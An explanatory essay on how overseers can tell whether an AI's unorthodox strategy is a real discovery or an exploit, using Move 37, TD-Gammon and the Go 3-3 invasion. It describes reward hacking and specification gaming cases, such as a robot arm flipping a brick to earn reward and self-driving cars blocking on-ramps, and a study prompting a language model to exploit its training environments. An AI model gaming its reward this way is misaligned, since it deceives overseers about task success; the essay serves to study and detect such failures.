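# How to tell whether an AI's unorthodox strategy is a real discovery or an exploit

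## The problem, and how game-playing programs choose their moves

Programs that learn by maximising a score sometimes settle on actions that trained humans would reject. Some of these actions are better than anything the humans knew. Others only look good because the program is exploiting a flaw in the score, the simulator or its usual opponent. The most famous unorthodox move by such a program is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in Seoul in March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

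In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures an enemy stone or connected group, and removes it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. But players compete mainly for territory, the empty points that their stones enclose. Territory in the corners and along the edges takes the fewest stones to enclose, because the edge serves as a wall. More than half of the board's 361 points lie on the outer three lines. Under the Chinese rules used in the Seoul match, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the points they enclose, and White gets an extra 7.5 points, called komi, as compensation for moving second.

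AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, played Black in the second game. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, in this case on the fifth line from the right-hand edge against a white stone on the fourth. A shoulder hit presses the opponent's stone towards the edge and builds influence in the centre, but it lets the opponent take territory along the edge. AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, explains in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn very young to make a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. On the fifth line it seems to concede too much, because White can enclose three lines of territory instead of the usual one or two. The computer scientist Regan at first took it for a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side (*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, 2016).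 Some players assumed that AlphaGo's human operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating in English, wrote in the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". Lee spent more than twelve minutes on his reply.

After the match, Google put the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move at 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that this figure comes from an AlphaGo network that DeepMind had trained to imitate strong human players, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game got the same figure, and it won him the game. AlphaGo also kept a separate estimate of its winning chances. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said after the second game that this estimate had pointed to a win from about midway, when, according to the American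 Go E-Journal, the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

Assessments of move 37 differ more than its fame suggests. Silver, who built AlphaGo with Hassabis, calls the move brilliant and credits it with winning the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it a hundred or so moves later. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, wrote on the day of the game that the shoulder hit made sense of some odd earlier moves and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. But the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, in Google's running report of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. Regan also cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37.

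Later engines (programs that play or analyse board games) probably provide better evidence about move 37, since they are stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016 and come from other developers. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that one of them, KataGo, would first exchange moves elsewhere and then play exactly the same shoulder hit. But the move hardly changes the engines' estimate of who is winning. Lee's answer was fine, and both players had other moves about as good. Move 37 was therefore a good move, but it probably didn't decide the game.

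The move may still have done damage simply by being strange, and Regan thought it a blow to Lee in human terms. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, lost a game to KataGo despite a two-stone head start. He said the third move was completely unexpected, made his preparation worthless and upset his composure (*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, *Yangcheng Evening News* [羊城晚报], 2026). A win over a rattled opponent is weaker evidence that a move is good than a careful analysis of the position.

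An overseer, meaning the person or team who must decide whether to accept, use or reward what an AI does, seldom has years to wait or a stronger engine to consult. When AlphaGo played Move 37, the professionals in Seoul could see only that it broke with expert practice, the moves that trained players regard as sound. Both a strategy that humans had never found and a bad strategy that the score wrongly rewards would look like that. In a less famous case from the fifth game of the match, Google's report describes an early AlphaGo move that resembled a mistake but might have been a creative new idea, and Redmond thought that AlphaGo's move 48 looked like its error in the previous game. AlphaGo won, but the win doesn't show whether the move was good.

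### How the programs learn and choose

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In Go, the program receives a single reward at the end of the game, for a win or a loss. That reward is very nearly the true objective, the thing the designers want. The robot's reward is only a proxy, a measurable score used in place of the true objective, which is a tidy house.

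A policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. AlphaGo's policy is a neural network that takes the board as input and gives every possible move a probability. For example, it might give 0.6 to one corner move, 0.3 to another, and split the remaining 0.1 among all the other moves. DeepMind first trained it to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online server. According to Dean, this imitation policy on its own won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs.

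The next stage was self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. If one copy tries an early invasion, training makes that invasion slightly more probable in later games after a win and less probable after a loss. After more than a million such games, the policy won 85% of its games against Pachi. Nothing in this process restricts the program to human habits. A recent KataGo network trained by self-play gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before looking ahead, whereas the imitation policy gave it 0.01%.

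AlphaGo's win-probability estimate comes from a second network, the value network. To train it, DeepMind had the self-play policy play another 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and fitted the network to predict the winner. An estimate of 0.7 therefore means that when this policy plays itself from positions like this one, the side in question wins about seven games in ten. The win rate could differ against perfect play or an opponent with a different style. If the policy mishandles some type of position with both colours, the estimate for those positions will also be wrong, and a viewer can't detect the error from the numbers the program displays.

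Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. In chess, players count a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9. If a queen takes a defended pawn, the player gains 1 point but loses 9 when the opponent recaptures. A program that compares moves by these values has to search at least two moves ahead to reject the capture, because one move ahead it counts only the gained pawn.

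Go is too big to search in full. With around 250 choices at each of around 150 moves, the tree has roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaGo's method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores a tiny part of it, one "visit" at a time, and Go programs count the amount of search in visits. Each visit goes to the move with the largest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the move's visits so far, N is the number of those visits, and P is the probability that the policy gives the move. The term u is a bonus for moves that the policy considers likely or that the search has rarely visited. At the end of each line, AlphaGo scores the position with the value network and, for some positions, with a quick simulated game to the finish. When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. P came from the imitation policy. A move with P = 0.0001 starts with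 a bonus 3,000 times smaller than a move with P = 0.3, so move 37 needed good results in the search to accumulate visits.

This report refers repeatedly to four programs. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play. AlphaZero (2018) started with only the rules and learned Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, through self-play. KataGo, an open-source Go engine that also learned through self-play, estimates the margin in points as well as the chance of winning. Stockfish, a chess engine, examines far more positions per second than AlphaZero and scores each with a formula that takes much less computation. People wrote this formula by hand until 2020, and it is now a small neural network.

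AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty. A move that gives away territory to remove a risk can therefore be right, because it raises the chance of winning, even if it looks like a blunder to anyone counting points.

### Openings, sacrifices and ratings

Expert practice is most settled at the start of a game. Go players learn joseki, corner patterns that earlier players refined over many centuries. Chess players learn opening theory, the recorded and analysed first moves of the game. A novelty is a move or strategy absent from the earlier record of expert play. In the opening, that record is so full that anyone with a database can check whether a move is new, though this doesn't establish whether it is good. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without human games, rediscovered the human joseki during 40 days of training and later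 discarded some of them for patterns of its own. That history is useful to an overseer because it shows that the program at least tried the human patterns before giving them up.

In the middle of a chess game, players rely on piece values much as Go players rely on joseki in the corners. Both summarize experience that players can use without calculating. Engines report their evaluations on the same scale as piece values, with +1 worth about a pawn. A sacrifice gives up material for something that piece values leave out, such as an attack on the king, so by piece values alone every sacrifice is an error.

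Players of both games measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. A player who is d points ahead should score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is 76% with a lead of 200 and 91% with a lead of 400. Silver (2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, reported that it won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080. But a rating depends on the opponents played, so a program can raise its rating a lot by beating its own earlier versions and then do worse against other opponents than that rating implies.

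### Five explanations of a surprising move

When a program departs from expert practice and its score rises or stays the same, an overseer can explain the result in five ways.

1. Genuine discovery: the departure serves the true objective better, and does so outside the conditions in which the program trained. The poker program Libratus made huge "overbets", sometimes staking everything on a pot of 100 or 200 dollars. Good players had long ignored such bets because bad players make them. Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, although its developers gave them a log each evening of every hand it had held. It is hard to blame a defeat on unfamiliarity after that much disclosure.

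2. Artifact of the score: the departure looks good only because the proxy is wrong. If the household robot's reward is for reducing visible clutter, it can do well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming: scoring well in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it.

3. Artifact of the simulator or rules. Here the score may be reasonable, but the program has found a bug or an omission in the world where it trains, such as a simulated wall that a robot can walk through. Dharna and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but separate it from a faulty score because the repair differs: the designers must mend the environment and can leave the reward alone. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since rewards and environment together define the task.

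4. Opponent-specific exploit: the strategy wins through a particular opponent's weakness and fails against others. Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk, liked to play Germany as a naval power. This left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because they saw no threat in a German fleet. The expert player Markus Zijlstra thinks that experienced humans could raise their average results by copying the plan, so it is more than a trick against one victim, but it works only as long as France holds back.

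5. Plain error. Nothing is wrong with the score or the rules; the program has misjudged the position. In the fourth game in Seoul, AlphaGo answered Lee's move 78 with a mistake at move 79 and went on to lose. A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that it was difficult to tease apart which of the program's weaknesses had led to the loss.

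## Why a high score cannot settle the question

Training can't separate these five explanations, because it makes an action more likely whenever the score goes up, whatever the reason. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay, that the same ingenuity produces both good and bad surprises. That ingenuity leads to a new solution the designers are glad to have, such as Move 37, if they have specified the task correctly, and to gaming if they have made a mistake. The essay's example of gaming is a simulated robot arm that flipped a toy brick upside down.

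Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. An arm that moves at random almost never does this, so a reward for stacking alone taught it nothing. The team therefore added smaller rewards for progress, so that at each time step the arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. They reasoned that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But in one version their code measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. The arm collected the reward for a grasp by turning the brick over, which raised that face.

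Suppose the published values applied to that version. A trial lasts 150 steps, so an arm that flips the brick at step 10 and then does nothing collects 0.25 × 140 = 35 points. An arm that picks the brick up properly at step 10 and holds it in the air also collects 35. An arm that takes 50 steps to stack the bricks collects 100 or a little more. An overseer could tell from the score that the flipping arm hadn't finished the task, but not that it had never picked up the brick. A bad outcome that earns only a mediocre reward can also do damage, because training can stall near it, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows.

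Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum and add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." This is right if it means that no test works until somebody has said what the outcome should be. Taken literally, it is too strong for their own example, because anyone who looks at the table can see that the red brick isn't on the blue one. The essay even lists the missing conditions: the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Designers who could list every condition in advance wouldn't have had the problem. In the Lego task, people can spot the forgotten condition by looking at the bricks, but looking doesn't help them judge a Go move that pays off a hundred moves later.

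A correct specification and a good result are also less closely linked than the essay suggests. Popov and colleagues did eventually teach the arm to stack bricks, using a reward built from partial credits, which is still a proxy. AlphaGo had a correct reward and still blundered at move 79 of its fourth game. Knowing whether the score is flawed is therefore not enough to tell whether a strategy is a discovery or an artifact. The essay is more convincing on how the danger grows as learning algorithms get stronger. A weak algorithm may never find the flip, while a stronger one trained on the same faulty reward may.

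### When a higher score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) the same under R₂. In most settings, rewards that come later count for somewhat less. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

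J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. The table compares this true reward with two possible scores, one that counts only the attic and one that counts the attic and the bedroom.

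| Policy | True reward | Attic-only score | Attic-and-bedroom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C: clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A robot that switches from B to A raises its attic-only score from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1, so the attic-only score and the true reward are a hackable pair. The attic-and-bedroom score ignores the kitchen but is safe here, because no switch among A, B and C, or among all eight combinations of rooms, raises it while lowering the true reward.

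This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose policy D always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9. D averages 0.9 on the attic-and-bedroom score and 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from D to A raises the score to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in the set the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

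The proof depends on a simple fact about rewards. A policy's value is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward counts in proportion to how often the policy collects it:

J(π) = Σ F(s,a) × R(s,a),

where F(s,a) is the (discounted) number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Value is therefore linear in these visit counts, and policies of equal value lie on a flat surface. Suppose R₁ and R₂ have differently tilted surfaces through the same policy. Between the surfaces lies a wedge where one value rises and the other falls, and an open set has room for a policy in that wedge. Only rewards with the same surfaces escape, and they must also increase in the same direction.

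Considering only near-optimal policies, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state, doesn't help because both sets still contain open sets. A finite set of policies helps if at least two of them have different visit counts, because every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant across the set. The attic-and-bedroom score is one such partner.

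Summaries often get the theorem wrong. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), for example, reports that hacking is ruled out only when the proxy or the true reward is constant. But a proxy that gives 2 points for every clean room ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and neither is constant. The mistake is easy to make because Skalse and colleagues' own abstract omits the case where the proxy and the true reward are equivalent. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also overstates the theorem by concluding that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy.

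Even for a hackable pair, the theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it. The definition also treats the score and the true reward symmetrically, although a policy with a low score and a very high true reward is no threat. Skalse and colleagues remark that a program learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Because of the theorem, though, an overseer cannot assume that a higher score means a better result. That inference is safe in general only if the score ranks policies just as the true objective does, and the overseer usually cannot check that. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

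### How far a useful score can be trusted

By this standard nearly every practical score is hackable, so calling a score hackable doesn't separate reasonable scores from silly ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from how designers choose a score. Designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that tends to accompany success there. The paper represents ordinary behaviour with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A score is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that score earns less true reward than the base policy does. If the base policy is expert practice, this test is close to an overseer's question of whether the new strategy is worse than what the experts already do.

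Their traffic example shows how a reasonable score fails. A few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true objective is to shorten everyone's total commute. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving, because faster traffic means shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while drivers on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the human-like base policy to about −57,380 under the trained one.

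Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of its standard deviations. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and very large if the new policy often does what the base policy hardly ever does.

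Suppose a new policy always makes the same move in a single decision, and the correlation is 0.99, which is higher than most designers could hope for. If the base policy makes that move half the time, χ² is 1 and the score has to rise by only 0.14 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If the base policy makes it once in 10,000 times, the figure Google gave for Move 37, χ² is 9,999 and the score has to rise by about 14 standard deviations. If the base policy never makes it, the theorem doesn't apply. So a score's good record on ordinary behaviour gives the least support for strategies that the base policy rarely or never uses, which are the ones an overseer most needs to check.

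One response is to penalise departures from the base policy during training. In the traffic simulation, the best such penalty brought the true reward to about −1,150, which is better than the human-like policy but worse than the −930 the cars reached when trained on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, so that a flaw in any one of them matters less.

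Neither definition measures how bad a failure is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which makes things worse but is hardly catastrophic. The paper compares the robot's performance with two reference values: what would have happened without the AI, and the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences. The closer the performance is to the second value, the more the AI has undone of what people have built up. An overseer could reasonably demand much stronger evidence when a mistake would undo much of that than when it would knock over a vase.

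### Why Go and chess are the favourable case

In Go and chess the program is rewarded for winning, which is what the designers want, so r in the bound above is 1 and the penalty for unusual behaviour vanishes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) says Move 37 was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the reward may be wrong, the paper says that a strategy nobody understands may be good and new to humans, or it may be bad and have led into unfamiliar situations where the reward is mistaken. Chess has a clear definition of winning. The video game StarCraft has a fairly clear one, though people may assume, without saying so, limits on how many actions per minute a program can take. For conversation, it is hard to write down any reward that matches what the designers want.

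But a correct reward doesn't guarantee good moves, because the program has to choose its moves long before the game ends, using an estimate of who will win. Suppose that in some type of position Black can win by capturing a large group, but the program overlooks the capture in 19 games out of 20, whichever colour it is playing. In self-play White wins 95% of the games from these positions, so the value network learns to estimate White's chance of winning at 95%. Against an opponent who always sees the capture, White's chance is zero, so the estimate is badly wrong even though every reward in training was correct.

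A longer search may not correct a Go program's error, because the same policy and value network guide the search. The search can miss a capture for the same reason that the program missed it in training. Researchers have beaten leading Go engines by steering them into positions that the engines misjudge.

Go and chess are still easier cases, because an overseer can rule out a faulty score almost from the start. The main remaining possibilities are that the strategy is a mistake or that it exploits a particular opponent. Other strong players can test for both by playing on from the disputed position. An overseer of the traffic system would first have to notice that average speed was the wrong thing to measure.

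### What a passed test is worth

The value of a test depends on how often artifacts pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 departures from expert practice, 20 are genuine and 80 are artifacts.

The overseer first uses a test that shares the training score, such as another evaluation with the same reward. It passes 95% of the genuine cases, which makes 19, and 80% of the artifacts, which makes 64. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a departure is genuine given that it passed is

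19 / (19 + 64) ≈ 23%.

The probability was 20% before the test, so the overseer has learned very little. Now suppose the overseer uses an independent test instead, one that doesn't share the score, simulator or evaluating network on which the strategy was trained. It passes 90% of the genuine cases, which makes 18, and 10% of the artifacts, which makes 8. The probability becomes

18 / (18 + 8) ≈ 69%.

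Slightly fewer genuine discoveries pass the independent test, but it is far more useful because artifacts seldom pass it. A pass multiplies the odds that a strategy is a genuine discovery by the pass rate for genuine discoveries divided by the pass rate for artifacts. That ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, for the shared test and 0.90 / 0.10, or 9, for the independent test.

Running the shared test again adds almost no evidence, because an artifact that passed because of a flaw in the score will pass again for the same reason. A second test with the same pass rates would raise the probability from 69% to about 95%, provided its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

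Demanding a higher score does not help much either, and a very high score may be a reason for more suspicion. Suppose the overseer raises the threshold on the shared test until only half of the genuine cases pass, while 60% of the artifacts still do. A pass then lowers the probability that the strategy is genuine from 20% to about 17%. This can happen because an exploit often scores higher than honest success would, as when the self-driving cars raised average speed by shutting other drivers out. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the score and the true reward improve together for a while, and then the true reward collapses as the score keeps rising.

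A low score is more informative than a high one. Only 1 genuine case and 16 artifacts fail the original shared test, so a failure cuts the probability that a strategy is genuine from 20% to about 6%. The training score is therefore a reasonable way to reject bad candidates, but a high score is poor evidence that a strategy is genuine.

The starting figure matters too. If only one departure in 100 is genuine, a pass on the independent test raises the probability to just 8%. The share could easily be that low when a program tries thousands of strategies and its developers look only at the highest scorers. Nobody has measured the real share. The closest figure comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who deliberately trained programs on flawed proxies. Skalse and colleagues report that reward hacking followed in five of the nine settings. But those settings were built to study the problem, so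 the figure is weak evidence of how common reward hacking is elsewhere.

In practice, independence is a matter of degree. A deeper search with the same network is barely independent. KataGo's favorable evaluation of Move 37 is much stronger evidence because it comes from a different network. But both programs trained through self-play, so KataGo could share some of AlphaGo's blind spots, and the true pass rate for artifacts might be well above 10%.

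### Does "genuine" depend on what the designers intended?

These calculations assume that each departure is either genuine or not, but some cases make that look doubtful. Dharna and colleagues recount how a team from DeepMind trained a program to control a tokamak, a machine that confines extremely hot plasma with magnetic coils. The program kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists hadn't thought possible. It used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again.

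One argument that "genuine" depends on intent is that the flipped brick is a failure only because Popov's team wanted a stack. Krakovna and colleagues themselves say that if the aim is only to find out how well an algorithm maximises a given reward, the loophole doesn't matter and the flip is a good sign. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes prompts that show the role of intent more clearly. One tells a language model to exploit its training environments whenever it can, because this will help the researchers understand them, and calls such exploits helpful. Another says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. A model that took exactly the same action under both prompts would be doing its job under the first and breaking the rules under the second.

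Whether a strategy works doesn't depend on whether the AI's designers wanted it. Nobody at DeepMind intended AlphaGo's Move 37, and it would have had the same effect on the position even if every professional in Seoul had disapproved of it. Designers can also be wrong about what serves their own aims. An overseer who throws out an excellent move because it looks ugly is making a mistake, which would be impossible if "genuine" meant only "approved by the designers". Avoiding that mistake is much of the reason for studying unorthodox strategies.

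The two views are more compatible than they first appear, because intent determines the objective, and whether a strategy serves that objective is then a matter of fact. But designers rarely write down the whole objective. Marklund and colleagues model this by treating designers as uncertain about their own reward function, which they could spell out given enough time but haven't. On this view, the physicists' objection revealed a requirement that already existed, since no one running a tokamak wants to break it. People interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) had similar experiences with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs to raise a score. One user described the effort of closing loopholes until the system searches for "the thing that you're actually looking for."

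The model probably overstates a little how well designers know what they want in advance. People sometimes decide only when they see a result, and an overseer who can change the objective afterwards can call any strategy a discovery or a cheat. A good safeguard is to write down the objective and its limits before looking at what the program has done. If an objection still comes up later, the overseer can ask whether the designers would have agreed to it beforehand. They would readily have agreed to the physicists' complaint about the coils. That complaint was also specific enough to act on. The team took those coils out of the program's control and retrained it, and the new controller held the plasma without straining the machine.

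## Machine novelties that experts took up

The rules of backgammon, Go, chess and poker define success in advance, so nobody can redefine it after seeing what a program has done. In each game, experts adopted a strategy that most of them had thought bad until a program used it. The strength of their change of mind as evidence depends on what caused it.

### Backgammon: the opening slot

Two backgammon players race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, moving as the dice allow. If a checker is alone on a point, an opposing checker can land there and "hit" it, and the hit checker must start again from the far end. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent. Each player numbers the points from their own finish, so 6/5 means moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point.

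In 1990, experts agreed on how to play the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. They "slotted", playing 6/5 and leaving a lone checker on the 5-point. If the opponent missed it, a second checker could join it on the next turn and form a valuable block. But the opponent hits it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, which sets the player back 20 steps in the race. The cautious alternative is to "split" the two rearmost checkers with 24/23, a move with little risk and little gain. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls slotting the near-universal choice of the previous 30 years. The former world champion Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalls that players had split for at least a century and a half before the 1970s. Slotting came in with a generation of chess masters who saw that they could make money at backgammon and won by building long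 blocks.

Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon through self-play, starting from random moves. Its neural network estimates a position's equity, the number of points a player would win from it on average. In late 1991 the program lost to three leading players by only 13 points over 51 games, and a later version lost to Bill Robertie by a single point over 40. TD-Gammon split its back checkers on all three opening rolls, 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1.

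In 1992, Robertie published the check that impressed experts, a rollout. To compare two plays by rollout, an analyst has a computer finish the game several thousand times from the position after each play, with different dice rolls. The play with the better average result is judged better. In TD-Gammon's rollout, that was the split.

A rollout is partly independent of the network's original judgement. If the network underestimates the slotted position by 0.1 points, the rollout removes that error, because it counts wins and losses under the real rules instead of using the estimate. But the same network chooses every move for both sides, so its playing weaknesses still affect the results. Many of the resulting errors cancel out when the two plays are compared, because both lead to similar positions. They don't cancel if one play leads more often to a type of game that the network plays badly.

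A player who slots and is hit may end up in a "back game", holding points deep in the opponent's territory and waiting for a late chance to hit. The early programs played back games very badly, and some top players suspected that this was why slotting did poorly. Woolsey (1995), in *Opening Rolls*, gave the same warning to anyone inclined to trust the rollouts completely. *Backgammon Openings*, a later guide, adds that a rollout shows only which play does best when the computer plays itself.

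Luck also limits what rollouts can show. Suppose the result of one game has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one play is really better by 0.03 points a game. That gap reaches twice its standard error only after 20,000 games with each play, because 1.5 × √(2 / 20,000) = 0.015. A computer can play that many games, but a person can't, since a 4-1 opens only one game in 15. Tesauro reports that a few top players tried the split after Robertie's article and that "notable tournament successes" brought it more followers, but those successes can hardly have shown which play was better.

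According to Tesauro, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments by March 1995. He may have exaggerated, because Woolsey, one of the world's best players, wrote that month that slotting and splitting were still the two most common ways to play a 2-1. Woolsey reported that in rollouts by three programs, the split was clearly better than the slot with 4-1, a little better with 5-1 and about equal with 2-1.

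Stronger programs later settled the argument about back games. As they got better at playing back games, slotting gained value with all three rolls, as the sceptics had predicted. But it overtook splitting only with 2-1, where The Gammon Press reports that the program Extreme Gammon now prefers it. Robertie attributes the difference to the other number in the roll. With 4-1, the 4 brings a checker to the 9-point, and 30 of the 36 possible next rolls then make a good block without the risk of slotting. With 2-1, the 2 brings a checker only to the 11-point, where it helps much less. TD-Gammon had therefore made a real discovery about 4-1, but its preference with 2-1 was probably due in part to its weak back games.

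Experts came to trust TD-Gammon well beyond the opening. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double 4 and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended moving two of the checkers differently, and its rollout estimated the improvement at nearly a tenth of a point. Most experts accepted this, according to Tesauro, although the recommendation and the rollout supporting it both came from TD-Gammon.

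### Go: the early invasion at the 3-3 point

A Go player often claims a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges. The opponent can invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point. In the textbook sequence, the invader takes the corner and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Professionals thought the wall was worth far more than the corner early in the game. Lin (2017) says in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that players would once have ridiculed an invasion under a 4-4 stone with no other stones nearby. Korean teachers forbade it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'*.

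Around New Year 2017, AlphaGo played 60 online games against top professionals under the name Master and won them all. It made the early invasion in two of them, at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. Redmond wrote in the American Go E-Journal (2017) that the invasion came up about 40 times in 50 games AlphaGo played against itself. He called it shocking, because professionals took it as common knowledge that the move was bad.

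AlphaGo also changed the moves that followed the invasion. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), DeepMind's own account, explains that the textbook sequence ends with exchanges that secure the invader's corner and complete the opponent's wall. AlphaGo left these out, which made its corner slightly less secure but left gaps in the opponent's wall. It could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later. Lin calls the omitted exchanges a blind spot, because everyone who had learned the sequence played them automatically. Professionals had been right that the textbook version gave away too much, but they had not asked whether the invader needed to play all of it.

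Professionals tested the invasion by playing it against each other, not by rollout. One of them, Li Zhe, argued that it takes away the base of the 4-4 stone, the space along the edge where it could make a secure group, and that the wall then becomes a target. On 27 April 2017 Li invaded at move 7 of an official game and broke up his opponent's position. The world champion Ke Jie then used the invasion in almost every official game and went on a winning streak. By 16 May he was playing it as early as move 6. His opponents tried several answers in those weeks, such as taking the next free move elsewhere or attacking the stones that Ke used to hem in the wall.

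This is useful evidence that the invasion was playable, because strong opponents had every reason to refute it and couldn't. It is weaker evidence that the invasion was better than the older moves, because Ke was the strongest human player and would have won most of these games with any sensible opening. Both players in the 16 May game also missed the right moment for a routine exchange, which Lin attributes to inexperience with the new shape. Ke's streak ended in a game in which he didn't invade. Lin calls that a coincidence, but such coincidences can make a move fashionable.

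The invasion then spread widely. *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019), a count posted on a Go forum, covers professional games from January to 21 November 2019. The most common form of the invasion appeared about once in every three games and the second most common about once in four, and five of the nine most frequent corner patterns began with the invasion. The compiler warns that the figures are slightly inexact, because the same pattern can occur twice in a game or arise from a different order of moves. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found that professional opening moves changed only modestly and briefly after AlphaGo. But that study concentrates on the first two moves of the game, and an invasion like Ke's comes several moves later.

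Leela Zero, which volunteers trained separately from DeepMind's programs, provided some confirmation when it also came to favour the invasion. In later versions another move overtook it as the most common pattern, according to 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, most likely because Leela Zero had begun to open on the 3-4 point as well, which left fewer 4-4 stones to invade. A program may therefore play a move less often without having found a fault in it.

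The evidence for AlphaGo Zero's own corner patterns is different, because the program adopted them only after trying joseki, the standard human corner sequences. But it compared the two by playing against copies of itself, so it may have chosen some of its patterns because of a weakness that all the copies shared.

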